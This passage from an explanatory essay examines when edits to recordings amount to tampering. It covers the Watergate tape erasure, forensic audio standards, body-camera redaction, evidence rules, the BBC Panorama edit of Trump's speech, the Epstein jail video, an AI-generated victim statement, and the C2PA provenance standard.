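The panel had the tape itself and the Uher 5000 machine that Woods had used. It listened to the buzz, studied its waveform and spectrum, and made test recordings on the Uher. It also treated the tape with a fluid containing fine magnetic particles, which gather on magnetised areas and make the pattern visible. When a tape machine starts or stops recording, its erase and record heads leave marks whose shape and spacing depend on the machine. The panel could therefore compare the marks in the gap with marks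 it had made on purpose.

The final report, dated 31 May 1974, concluded that the tape was an original and that the erasure was made directly on it. The Uher recorder had probably produced the entire buzz. The panel identified at least five, and possibly as many as nine, separate segments and concluded that somebody had made them by operating the keys by hand. A single accidental key press while a foot was on the pedal would not explain that pattern. The erased stretch had probably contained speech, but the panel knew of no way to recover it.

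Critics disputed the finding that somebody had worked the keys by hand. The security company Dektor argued that a faulty diode in the Uher's power supply could have switched the recording circuits off and on, leaving similar marks without anyone touching the keys. The panel considered this explanation and rejected it. However, the panel had replaced the diode during its tests, so critics could no longer examine the machine as Woods had used it. SWGDE now tells examiners to get permission before testing an evidence device and to warn the owner that testing may change it.

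The panel did not determine who had erased the tape or why. The US National Archives gave up trying to recover the speech in 2003, after tests on sample tapes had failed.

### Objections and the examiners' replies

Most people who receive a doubtful recording have a copy from a messaging app and need an answer that day, whereas the Watergate panel had the original tape, the suspected machine and several months. If the app has converted the file, the examiner can no longer analyse the original's format. IJNet's *Tips and tools for conducting forensic audio investigations* (2025) describes forensic audio analysis as difficult for journalists and underused by them.

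Examiners can reply that a poor copy limits any method, and that "inconclusive" is an honest result. SWGDE ranks the ways of obtaining a recording, from the original media or recorder down to exact copies, converted files and, if nothing better is available, a recording made through a cable from the headphone socket. It rules out playing the sound through a loudspeaker into a microphone. Its most useful advice, which is easy to follow even outside a laboratory, is to keep the file that the device made and work on a copy.

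A more serious objection is that a documented, repeatable process can still give a wrong result. If a filter turns one consonant into another, a second examiner using the same settings will get the same wrong consonant. AI enhancement can make this worse by inventing detail, which was one concern when a Washington court excluded an enhanced video in *State v. Puloka* (2024).

Even without AI, people may repeat a process exactly and still disagree about the result. At the trial of the South Carolina lawyer Alex Murdaugh in 2023, prosecutors played a police interview about the killing of his wife and son. An investigator testified that Murdaugh had said "I did him so bad." The defence argued that he had said "they did him so bad" and played the passage more slowly. Slowing speech is a standard technique that SWGDE lists for disputed utterances, and anyone could have repeated the playback at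 the same speed. The investigator still heard "I", and nobody asked the jurors to rule on which word Murdaugh had used.

Examiners reply that their standards require methods to be valid as well as repeatable. SWGDE permits only peer-reviewed methods in authentication, and it wants examiners to test unpublished enhancement algorithms before using them. For ENF analysis, it recommends blind trials on recordings whose history the organisers know. Such trials can expose an error that every examiner makes, because they compare results with the known history instead of with another examiner's results.

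It is less certain how well laboratories meet this demand. British rules require them to have a procedure for checking casework, but according to *Roundtable*, a session at a 2026 conference on forensic speech and audio, there was no specific guidance on what these procedures should include in speech and audio laboratories. Earnshaw and colleagues (2026) were recruiting laboratories for a shared exercise to test the quality of their work. Without published error rates from such exercises, a court can confirm that an examiner followed the procedure but has little basis for judging how often it gives a wrong answer.

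Neural editing can also produce changes that the authentication tests were not designed to detect. An editor that reconstructs a whole sentence may leave no join for the waveform test to find, and an infilled word may even continue the background hum. File headers and traces of repeated compression can still show that the recording has been processed, but not which word was changed. Software trained to recognise synthetic speech may help, if it proves reliable.

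Outside the laboratory, the four conditions are too strict for some edits and too loose for others. A podcaster who removes 200 hesitations has no reason to log each one, since nobody will rely on the pauses. Yet the auditor could delete "not" and still meet all four conditions by keeping the original, working on a copy and noting that the cut ran from 7:42.30 to 7:42.50 in a named version of a named program, so that anyone could repeat it exactly. People who heard only the edited call would still believe that the manager had admitted approving the payment.

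Examiners would answer that this is not enhancement, because deleting a word doesn't make the recording clearer. SWGDE also expects the examiner to compare the result with the unprocessed recording before releasing it, and suggests supplying a copy of the submitted audio with the enhanced version. The answer is sound, but it relies on the purpose of the edit and on what the listener receives, and the four conditions include neither. In a court case, the opposing lawyer can ask for the notes and the original. But when the auditor emails the edited call to a colleague, the notes stay on the auditor's computer, and the colleague has no reason to ask for them.

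## The view that a cut is honest when it is marked and the full recording is kept

If a tone had replaced the word "not" in the auditor's edited call, the colleague who received it would have known something was missing and could have asked for the full recording. People who release recordings to the public often judge edits by what the recipient can tell. They accept a cut if a mark shows where it is, somebody keeps the full recording, and the remaining words still mean what they did before.

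The law sometimes requires part of a recording to be removed or hidden. Under EU data protection law, a customer filmed by a shop's camera can ask for a copy of the footage, but the copy must not harm the rights of others, so the shop may have to hide the other customers. American federal courts generally let a filing show only the last four digits of a bank account number, so a lawyer who filed a transcript of the auditor's call would have to remove the other digits of the number the auditor read out at 5:30.

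Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency that withholds the exempt part of a record must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. It must normally also show how much it deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. Journalists mostly cut for length, and whether they mark the cut depends largely on their own editorial codes.

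### Redacting police body-camera footage

American police first piloted body cameras in 2012. According to R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, the federal government announced $75 million to expand their use nationwide after an officer shot Michael Brown in 2014. The cameras record how officers behave, which the public has good reason to see, but they also record bystanders, children and the insides of people's homes.

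A California law that took effect in July 2019 requires police to release most recordings of officer shootings and serious uses of force within 45 days, according to Route Fifty's *How AI technology helps police protect citizens’ identities* (2019). The law allows longer delays in some investigations. As passed, it lets a department blur or distort parts of a recording to protect someone's privacy, but the redaction must not stop viewers from fully understanding the events, and the department may not edit the recording in any other way. Ohio, Nevada and Florida had their own versions by 2019.

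Departments without redaction software may withhold a whole recording. A police sergeant in Ohio told Biometric Update that everyone he consulted had said his department could do this, but his chief refused to withhold an entire video over four seconds of footage. The chief's first idea was to film the screen with a phone while someone held paper over part of the screen.

An editor can mute private words or cover them with a tone, so later time codes still match the original. A tone also marks the edit, whereas listeners may mistake silence for a pause. To hide part of the picture, the editor can cover it with a solid mask or blur it, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. A weak blur may leave enough information to identify someone, because it is calculated from the pixels it is meant to hide.

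A moving face has to be hidden in every frame. A detector draws a box around each face it finds, and a tracker links the boxes that belong to the same person across frames. If the detector misses a face for a few frames, the tracker can estimate the box's position from the frames before and after.

Detectors often miss faces that are much larger or smaller than they expect. The developers of *InFlux++* (2026), a video dataset, ran their face detector on each frame at three resolutions and pooled the results. This can produce several boxes for one face, so the software measures how much two boxes overlap:

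IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside either box)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so their IoU is 0.67. InFlux++ used a limit of 0.5, so its software would treat the two boxes as the same face and keep only the one with the higher confidence score.

Working with body-camera companies, Microsoft first tried to fully automate redaction by hiding every face in a video. It then split the process into detection and redaction, because police did not want every face hidden and the software sometimes missed faces. *Video Analysis for Body-worn Cameras in Law Enforcement* (2016) forecast that within five years automatic redaction would need little or no manual checking. In the *How to* guide from CaseGuard, a redaction company, a person still checks for missed faces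 and removes unnecessary blurs from police officers.

Most public error measurements come from street and driving footage, and comparable figures for body cameras are hard to find. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) counts a face or number plate as protected if the blur covers at least 80% of its box. It ranks methods by the share of objects they protect and treats false alarms as less important, because nobody can undo the exposure of a face after release, while a false alarm only blurs a few extra pixels. False alarms can matter more in police video, where a needless blur might cover an officer's hands.

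*Smart City Intersections* (2022), a test at a road junction, counted a miss only when more than a quarter of the face or plate was exposed. A face with 22% showing would pass this test but fail the driving test. The junction software consistently missed objects partly hidden by tree branches or other pedestrians. The testers left out objects too small to identify.

A detector that scores well on single frames can still leave a person exposed. Suppose a bystander's face is visible for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, and a detector finds it in 99% of frames. It will miss about three of the 300 frames, and a viewer needs to pause on only one of them to see the face. If each miss were independent, the chance of hiding the face throughout would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Tracking the face from frame to frame improves these odds, but it helps less when a branch hides part of the face for many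 frames in a row.

Sound redaction practice therefore involves more than running the detector:

- The department exports a new file with the masks and tones built into the picture and sound. It checks that the file has no spare audio track, caption, thumbnail or metadata that reveals what it removed.
- Viewers can see or hear where each redaction is. A realistic generated face protects the bystander's identity but hides the fact that anyone changed the picture, so it needs a caption.
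- A log gives the time, method and reason for each redaction and the name of the person who made it. For the auditor's call, the reason would be "bank account number", without the digits.
- The original stays sealed, with its hash stored separately, so that a court or independent reviewer can check the log against it.

### Completing a clip in court

A marked clip can still mislead by what it leaves out. American federal courts deal with this through Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, often called the rule of completeness. When one side introduces all or part of a statement, the other can have the rest of it, or a different statement, introduced immediately. The added material must be something that "in fairness ought to be considered" together with the first, in the wording reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*.

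Suppose the company sues the manager and plays the clip from 7:20 to 8:00, in which the manager says, "I did not approve the payment." The company has records of the approval and wants to prove that the manager lied to the auditor. But at 9:00 the manager said, "Sorry, I was thinking of another payment. I did approve that one." Under Rule 106, the manager's lawyer can ask the judge to have that passage played immediately after the clip, instead of days later when the defence presents its case.

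The company might object that the passage is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Before 2023, courts disagreed about whether this objection could keep out the rest of a statement. Some held that a party who introduced a misleading portion forfeited the right to object to the part needed to correct it (committee report in an agenda packet, Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025). The amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 settled the conflict for federal courts, so the manager can now introduce the passage despite a hearsay objection.

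Fairness also limits what the manager can add. The exchange about the invoice at 4:10 might be admitted if it helps to identify the payment, but the account number at 5:30 would not correct anything in the clip. The manager has no automatic right to have all 12 minutes played.

The amendment also extended Rule 106 to unrecorded spoken statements. If the manager had corrected the answer in an unrecorded call the next day, the rule could cover that correction, although Atlanta's John Marshall Law School (2023) points out that the manager would still need admissible evidence that the statement was made. State rules can be narrower. Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (2025) covers only written or recorded statements and does not address hearsay.

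Redactions can raise the same dispute. In *Charlie Willie Steven v. State of Alaska*, Wollenberg records that prosecutors in a sexual assault trial played a redacted telephone call between the defendant and the complainant. On appeal, the defendant argued that the redactions had unfairly altered the meaning of his words and that the jury should have heard the whole call. The state replied that the omitted parts were hearsay when he offered them himself. In either kind of dispute, the opposing side needs the full recording to know what to ask for.

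### The Panorama edit of Trump's speech

On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?* The documentary included Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, which he gave shortly before his supporters stormed the Capitol. According to BBC News' *BBC has questions to answer over edited Trump speech, MPs say*, Trump had told the crowd that they would walk to the Capitol and cheer on members of Congress. In the documentary, he appeared to tell them that they would walk there and then to say "I'll be there with you" and "we fight like hell".

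The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the programme had joined three quotations from two sections of the speech. BBC News reported that the sections were more than 50 minutes apart, and Trump's lawyers say 55. The words about fighting came from a passage about corruption, and the edit left out Trump's call for supporters to make their voices heard "peacefully and patriotically".

Viewers had no clear sign that two pieces of footage had been joined. In a November 2025 retraction quoted by Press Gazette, the BBC accepted that it had unintentionally given the impression of "a single continuous section of the speech" and of a direct call for violence.

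Screen Power, a newsletter by a former television news producer, argues that a white flash at the cut would have avoided the affair. A flash would have shown that the words were not continuous, but viewers still would not have known how much time separated the extracts, what "fight" referred to or that Trump had also called for peaceful protest. Captions giving the time of each extract would have helped with the timing, but viewers would have needed to hear more of the speech to learn the rest.

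The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, reached a similar conclusion in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He told MPs that BBC News had wanted to apologise for the splice, an apology he considered "necessary, but not sufficient". He was more concerned about the impression left by the order of the material, including the placing of footage of a march by the Proud Boys, a far-right group.

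The BBC's guideline is less clear on this point. It tells programme makers not to intercut material in a way that gives a materially misleading impression of events, "unless clearly signalled to the audience". Read literally, this allows even a misleading edit if it is clearly signalled. *BBC review into itself concludes NO PROBLEM with editing guidelines* (Bunn, 2025) reports that an internal review in December 2025 nevertheless concluded that the editing guidelines needed no changes.

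The edit also had defenders. Shah told MPs in a letter that BBC journalists had wanted to convey how Trump's supporters understood the speech (BBC News, *BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full*). Prospect called the edit wrong but doubted that it was misleading in the way its main critic alleged, noting that 57 of 100 senators had voted against Trump at his impeachment trial. That vote may support a judgement about Trump's responsibility for the riot, but it is not evidence that he spoke those words in that order.

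The full speech was public all along, yet Shah told MPs that the BBC had received no complaints by May 2025, seven months after the broadcast. More than 500 arrived after a newspaper that November published a leaked memo about the edit. Two years before *Panorama*, the BBC's *Newsnight* had joined similar lines from the speech, and The Anglo-Celt's *BBC accused of misleading viewers on Trump speech* reports that Trump's former chief of staff had objected on air. He knew the speech well enough to notice. A visible mark might have given viewers who didn't know it a reason to look up the original.

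The BBC's director general and its head of news resigned on 9 November 2025. The BBC apologised to Trump but denied defaming him, and in December Trump sued it in Florida for $10 billion. On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz allowed the defamation claim to proceed and dismissed a claim under Florida's law on unfair business practices. According to The Brussels Times' *U.S. judge refuses to dismiss Trump's defamation suit against the BBC*, he wrote that the BBC knew or should have known that the result could not be truthful, given the time between the two statements. He did not decide whether Trump could prove his case. IBTimes UK's *Judge Refuses To Toss Trump's $10B BBC Suit* (2026) gave 1 December as the deadline for the BBC's response and 11 December for Trump's testimony under oath.

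### The "raw" video from Epstein's jail

The financier Jeffrey Epstein died in a Manhattan jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. In July 2025, the US Department of Justice and the FBI released nearly 11 hours of video from a camera near his cell to support their conclusion that he had killed himself. They called it the "full raw" recording and said it would have captured anyone entering his tier from the common area, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Missing minute’ in Epstein surveillance video may not be missing*.

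The technology magazine WIRED gave the file to two independent forensic experts. PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* (2025) says they found traces of the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro in the file's metadata, including a record of the clips used. Somebody had assembled the file from at least two clips and saved it several times. Another WIRED article, Mehrotra's *The FBI's Jeffrey Epstein Prison Video Had Nearly 3 Minutes Cut Out*, reported that one source clip was about 2 minutes and 53 seconds longer than the part used.

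Mediaite's *Nearly 3 Minutes Cut From Jeffrey Epstein Prison Video* reports that the first clip originally lasted 4 hours and 19 minutes, but in the released video it stopped at 11:58:58 pm. The second clip began at midnight, so the released video lacked about 62 seconds. Attorney General Pam Bondi attributed the gap to a system reset. If the nearly three minutes of trimmed footage continued at normal speed from the cut, they ran until about 12:01:51 am, covering the whole gap and overlapping the second clip by almost two minutes. The Daily Beast also noted that the clips might overlap, so the figure of nearly three minutes overstates what viewers missed. The metadata gave the clip's length but could not show its contents.

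A video analyst working with CBS News concluded that the Epstein jail video was probably a screen capture, not a direct export from the jail's system. It also ran slightly fast, lasting 10 hours and 53 minutes instead of 11 hours. None of this proves an attempt to deceive. According to Mediaite's *Epstein Prison Video Was Allegedly ‘Modified’ Before Being Made Public*, WIRED's experts said the metadata did not show deceptive manipulation.

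Marking the edit would have solved more of the problem here than in the *Panorama* case. A caption could have said that the video was a screen recording, that it joined two clips at midnight and that about a minute was missing. Officials would then have had no false description to defend, and nobody has shown that the join changed the meaning of the footage on either side. Viewers would still have needed the missing footage to see what happened during that minute. In September 2025, a committee of the House of Representatives released a version that included it.

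### When the public cannot see the full recording

Keeping an original does little for viewers who can never see it, and it may not be kept for long. Most American police departments discard body-camera recordings after 90 days unless they are part of an investigation, according to figures from the Police Executive Research Forum quoted by Princeton Engineering. If a department posts a short clip on day 80 and a viewer questions it two weeks later, the full recording may already be gone.

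Preservation can also fail after somebody asks for it. A lawyer for Epstein's former cellmate asked the jail to keep video of an earlier incident in their cell, in July 2019. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the jail's computer had listed the wrong cell for his client, and that technical errors had left no copy on the backup system.

Supporters of marked cuts can answer that a sealed original is still useful if someone independent can inspect it. A court can examine private footage without publishing it, and a regulator can sometimes order its release. Trump had already sued CBS over an interview with Kamala Harris when the US Federal Communications Commission released the full footage in early 2025. Fox News' *Pressure mounts on CBS, Paramount* reported that CBS had used the first half of one answer in a preview and the second half in the main programme. Anyone could now compare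 both clips with the complete answer, but the dispute continued. Trump doubled his claim to $20 billion, and CBS's parent company, Paramount, later settled for $16 million.

In a workplace inquiry, there may be no court or regulator to ask. If the auditor has the only full copy of the call, a colleague who hears a tone over the missing word can only ask the auditor who removed it. The colleague is better protected if the company's lawyers receive an exact copy and its hash before the auditor edits anything.

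## The view that deception, and not the type of edit, makes tampering

On this view, an edit becomes tampering when somebody uses it to deceive a person who relies on the recording. Neither the type of edit nor the lack of a mark makes it tampering. A podcaster can cut hesitations without marking the cuts and mislead nobody, but the same unmarked cuts in the auditor's call could mislead an inquiry into whether the manager had lied.

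### The argument from disclosure, consent and reliance

Zhang and colleagues make this argument in their October 2026 survey of partial editing. They compare a podcast whose makers disclose that they corrected a speaker's intonation with a fraudulent call in which somebody has secretly changed the speaker's identity. Both are partial edits, but they think a detector should flag only the call. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

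1. The same operation can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one.
2. An edit needs catching only if someone relies on the recording without knowing about the edit, the edit violates what that person takes for granted, and harm results.
3. Nobody can read disclosure, consent or a listener's assumptions from the waveform.
4. A detector can therefore show at most that somebody edited a recording, not that the edit was harmful.

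The auditor's call supports the claim that the same edit can serve opposite purposes. A trainer might delete "not", removing exactly the same samples as a forger would, and then play both versions to new auditors to show them how cutting a fifth of a second can reverse an answer.

Listeners also rely on different things in a recording. A colleague who wants to know whether the manager approved the payment relies on the words, so reducing the traffic noise does no harm. An engineer judging whether the manager could hear the question relies on the noise itself, so the same reduction would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to editors that rebuild a whole recording to change one word. Whether a detector should flag the rebuilt but otherwise unchanged words depends on whether the user needs the original signal or only the original content.

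The condition that harm must result is harder to defend. If the colleague never opens the forged call, it harms nobody, yet most people would still consider it a forgery. The condition works better if it also covers harm that the editor intended or should have expected.

The role of consent in the argument is unclear. Zhang and colleagues include lack of consent among the things that make an edit harmful, but not in their test for which edits need catching. If the manager agreed to the deletion of "not" so that the two of them could mislead an investigator, the edit would still be dishonest. Suppose instead that the auditor published a clearly labelled recording in which a clone of the manager's voice confesses. Disclosure would protect listeners, who would know that the recording was artificial, but the manager could still object to the use of the voice, since consent mainly protects the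 speaker.

The claim about the waveform is slightly too strong. A spoken notice that a recording is edited is part of the waveform, and the signal may also contain indirect evidence of intent, such as the separate segments in the Watergate erasure. A smoothly crossfaded cut that removes exactly the word "not" is unlikely to be an accident. But this evidence would not distinguish the trainer from the forger, because both made the cut on purpose.

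### How criminal law draws the line

Criminal law reaches a similar result. Offences of tampering with evidence generally combine an act, a proceeding that the person has in mind, and an intent. Sections 1519 and 1512(c) of Title 18 of the United States Code are two federal examples. Another is section 241.7 of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. The nearest offence in England and Wales is perverting the course of justice, which judges developed through case law.

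| Offence | Act | Proceeding | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1519 | Altering, destroying, concealing or falsifying a record, document or tangible object | A matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency, or a bankruptcy case, including one the person only contemplates | Acting knowingly, to impede, obstruct or influence the matter |
| Section 1512(c)(1) | Altering, destroying, mutilating or concealing a record, document or other object, or attempting to | An official federal proceeding, which need not have begun | Acting corruptly, to impair the item's integrity or availability for the proceeding |
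| Model Penal Code 241.7 | Altering, destroying, concealing or removing an item, or making, presenting or using a false one | An official proceeding or investigation that the person believes is pending or about to begin | To impair the item's truth or availability or, with an item known to be false, to mislead a public servant |
| Perverting the course of justice | Any act that tends to pervert the course of justice | Court proceedings or an investigation, including one that may follow | To pervert the course of justice |

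The maximum sentence is 20 years under either federal section and life under the English offence, but the Model Penal Code treats tampering as a misdemeanour. None of the four offences depends on the type of edit, and none requires the deception to succeed. In *R v Vreones* (1891), an English court upheld the conviction of a man who had tampered with sealed samples of wheat intended for an arbitration, although no arbitrator used them.

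The second paragraph of section 1512(c) applies to anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" an official proceeding. Prosecutors used it against Joseph Fischer, who had entered the Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this paragraph applies only if the person impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding. Altering a recording still falls under the first paragraph. The Court also said that the second paragraph can cover creating false evidence, so it could apply to a synthetic call made without altering any existing file.

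The tampering offences do not match the deception view exactly. Someone who destroys a recording to keep it from a grand jury can be guilty without telling anyone anything false. Some deception also falls outside the offences, because a private company's internal inquiry is not an official proceeding. If the auditor deleted "not" only to mislead the company, the manager might have a civil claim and the company might dismiss the auditor, but these offences would not normally apply. They could apply if the auditor expected the file to reach federal investigators.

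### The same edit with and without a crime

Suppose federal investigators are looking into the payment, and at 7:41, just before the manager's answer, a faint voice in the manager's office says, "Say no." The auditor runs a voice-isolation tool, which keeps the main speaker and removes everything else, including the traffic and the faint voice. If the auditor wanted only a clearer copy and had not noticed the voice, the auditor lacked the intent that section 1519 requires. The auditor was careless not to check what the tool had removed, but carelessness is not enough for this offence. If the auditor had heard the voice, used the tool to hide it from the investigators and destroyed the original, the same processing would be a crime.

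The processed files could have the same hash in both cases, and the logs of settings could be identical. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a message in which the auditor mentioned the voice. An innocent auditor who had kept the original could hand it over.

Muting the account number at 5:30 can also be innocent or criminal. In a copy for training new staff, it protects the account holder. But suppose the account belongs to the auditor, who mutes the number in the only surviving copy so that investigators won't find out whose it is. A tone marks the edit, and the auditor's log correctly gives the reason as "bank account number". The investigators can tell that something is missing, but the auditor has still concealed evidence from them.

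An edit made with speech synthesis can also be honest in one setting and deceptive in another. At 4:10, the manager says of the invoice, "Yes, on Monday." With the manager's agreement, a business school uses a voice clone to change "Monday" to "Friday" in a published case study, and tells students that it has altered some details to disguise the company. If the company made the payment on Wednesday, the same change in a copy for investigators would make it appear that the manager had not seen the invoice until after the payment. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who gave investigators the business school's version, knowing it was false and meaning to mislead them, would be tampering with evidence even if someone else had made the edit.

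### An openly artificial victim statement

A sentencing hearing in Arizona tested whether disclosure is enough. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey at a traffic light near Phoenix in November 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the hearing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's family played an AI-generated video of him speaking to the court, using words written by his sister, Stacey Wales. It was the first use of the technology at a sentencing in Arizona, according to *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing* (Pereira, 2025). The artificial Pelkey began by calling himself a version "recreated through AI" (KJZZ, *AI video of his victim played during trial*, 2026). He then told Horcasitas that he believed in forgiveness.

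Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Judge Todd Lang imposed ten and a half, the longest term available to him. He said he "loved that AI" and, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), told the family they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". That remark suggests he understood where the words came from. But he also called what he had heard "genuine" and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness".

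Horcasitas appealed, and his lawyer argued that the video didn't reveal who had written the words and that he had no meaningful chance to rebut them, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The family's lawyers said that Arizona law did not require victims to disclose their statements in advance. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to the sister. The state added that the video was consistent with something Pelkey himself had written, which his brother had read to the court.

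On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing. Brown's *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026) explains that the judges found the artificial part of the video unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from Pelkey. They did not object to the genuine footage of him in the same video. They noted that the artificial Pelkey had called the video "a true representation" of himself, and wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error." Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes both passages.

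The defence had not objected at the hearing, so Horcasitas had to meet the demanding standard of fundamental error. The court explains why the video was unreliable more convincingly than it explains how the video affected the sentence. The judges acknowledged that the record did not show precisely what part the video had played, but said there was "no question" that it had played one. Wales told 404 Media that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although Bot Mutiny points out that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times. KJZZ reported on 30 October 2026 that prosecutors are appealing to the state Supreme Court, so the ruling may not stand.

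The deception view explains why nobody accused the family of tampering, since they openly disclosed in the video that it was artificial. Defenders of this view could add that a disclosure must cover whatever the listener relies on. Lang learned from the opening how the family had made the video, but he treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own, and the only support for the exact words was Pelkey's sister's belief about what he would have said. A caption naming her as the author would have addressed this more directly.

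The appeal judges went further, because they thought the lifelike figure gave Wales's words an authority that no label could remove. A recording can therefore be free of deception and still be unfit for a court to rely on. Wales has said that she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing. Lang or his successor would then hear the same message as hers.

### Edits that circulate without their explanation

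The main objection to the deception view is that it gives software makers no rule to apply at the moment of the edit. When the trainer and the forger each delete "not" from a transcript, the software receives the same command. It could require a reason, but the forger could lie, and the software cannot predict how the file will be used later. The lack of a rule is one reason some people want editing tools to require consent or refuse some requests.

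An honest edit can also become misleading without any further change. Suppose the trainer emails both versions of the call to the class with an explanation. A trainee forwards only the altered file, a messaging app renames it, and the person who receives it believes that the manager has confessed. The recording now meets every condition in the test that Zhang and colleagues propose, although nobody meant to deceive anyone. Zhang and colleagues expect verification to depend increasingly on information that the editing system puts into the file, such as a watermark.

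Defenders of the view reply that the law already assigns responsibility to the person who presents the recording. In an American court, whoever offers a recording has to support their claim about what it is, and professional rules forbid lawyers to offer evidence they know to be false. The software maker cannot know who will hear the recording or why, but the presenter knows both and can ask for the original before using it. If the trainee's file reached investigators, they could trace it back to the trainer, who still has the unaltered call.

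This reply works well when the presenter has to appear and answer questions. It is much weaker when someone posts the file anonymously, or when an employer acts on it without asking where it came from. The manager might lose a job even though the trainer, the trainee and the person who passed the file on all believed they were acting honestly. If the altered version had opened with a spoken notice, everyone who played it from the beginning would have heard it, but anyone could have removed it with the same editing software.

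## The view that every edit should be recorded in the file

A spoken notice is easy to remove because it is ordinary sound and nothing else in the file depends on it. Supporters of provenance records want a notice that is mathematically tied to the recording. Each editing program would add to it, and the recipient's software could check it.

Supporters of this view argue that an edit is easiest to document when it is made. When someone deletes "not" from a transcript, the editing program has the word, its start and end times and the method of the cut. Once the program has exported the file and closed, an examiner has to infer all of this from traces in the sound. Better editing software leaves fainter traces, but a record written at the time of the edit remains just as easy to read.

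Ordinary metadata already records some edits by accident, as experts found with the Epstein jail video. But anyone could have deleted or rewritten that metadata beforehand, and the experts would have had no sure way to tell.

### What a Content Credential contains

The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls the records Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) defines them in version 2.3 of its technical specification, dated 5 January 2026.

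A program that creates or edits a file writes a manifest with three parts. The first is a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the device model or the edits made. The second is the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. The third is a digital signature on the claim. The program makes the signature with a secret number called a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody later changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they change the claim to match, the signature check fails.

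Three kinds of assertion matter most for editing. An ingredient assertion identifies a file used to make the new one and can refer to that file's manifest. An actions assertion lists what the program did. A hard binding contains a hash of the new file, so that nobody can attach the manifest to a different recording. Each new manifest joins the earlier ones to form the file's history.

The public key comes in a certificate, a document in which an issuer confirms who holds the key. C2PA preferred established technology, including X.509 certificates, the type that secure websites use (C2PA, 2025). Anyone can create a certificate for themselves, so C2PA keeps a trust list of issuers it accepts. A manifest can therefore be valid, meaning that every hash and signature is correct, without being trusted.

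Since version 2.0, published in January 2024, the trust list has been meant for certificates issued to hardware and software. The signature on the auditor's edited call would identify the editing program, not the auditor, so it can't replace a chain of custody.

### Binding the record to sound and video

A file can't contain its own hash, because inserting the hash would change the file. The hard binding therefore leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifest. It may leave out other parts, including some ordinary metadata, although C2PA recommends covering metadata where possible. The signer vouches for a location or date only if it appears among the assertions the signer created, even when the hash covers it.

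The manifest's location depends on the file format. A WAV file has a separate block for it, and an MP3 file can hold it in the ID3 tag, which also stores the title and artist. M4A recordings use the same family of containers as MP4 video. Version 2.3 added support for Ogg Vorbis, another common audio format.

Streaming services often divide an MP4 video into fragments of a few seconds each, and a player has to check each fragment before the rest arrive. C2PA allows for this with a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each fragment, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. With eight fragments, a player can check the fifth using three other hashes: the sixth fragment's hash, the combined hash of the seventh and eighth, and the combined hash of the first four. Checking one of *n* fragments takes about log₂ *n* extra hashes, or ten for a stream of 1,024 fragments.

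The tree also helps locate a change made after signing, because a fragment that fails verification narrows the change to a few seconds. The tree can't locate an edit made before signing, because the program computes the hashes from the edited sound. For live broadcasts, where the later material doesn't exist yet, version 2.3 lets the broadcaster sign the stream segment by segment.

### The vocabulary of actions

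C2PA gives standard names to common edits. Every standard manifest must include either "created", for a new file, or "opened", for one based on an existing file. For the auditor's call, the most relevant names are these:

| Change to the recording | C2PA action |
|---|---|
| Reducing traffic noise | c2pa.enhanced, for improvements that do not alter the meaning |
| Applying a visual filter or style | c2pa.filtered |
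| Removing a stretch of time | c2pa.trimmed |
| Muting the account number | c2pa.edited, the general name for changes to the content |
| Replacing speech on a soundtrack | c2pa.dubbed, with c2pa.translated if the language changes |
| Generating a whole recording with AI | c2pa.created, with a source type meaning AI-generated |
| Inserting a synthetic "whole" | c2pa.edited, with a source type meaning partly AI-generated |

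An action can also carry the time range affected, the program used, its settings and a description. Most of this detail is optional.

The software has to judge which name fits each edit. C2PA calls a change editorial if it alters the intent or meaning of the content. A program that reduces noise will normally record the edit as "enhanced", even if its filter removes the *t* of "not" along with the traffic noise. The record would correctly identify the tool the auditor used but give little indication of how the edit changed the sentence.

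### A manifest for the auditor's call

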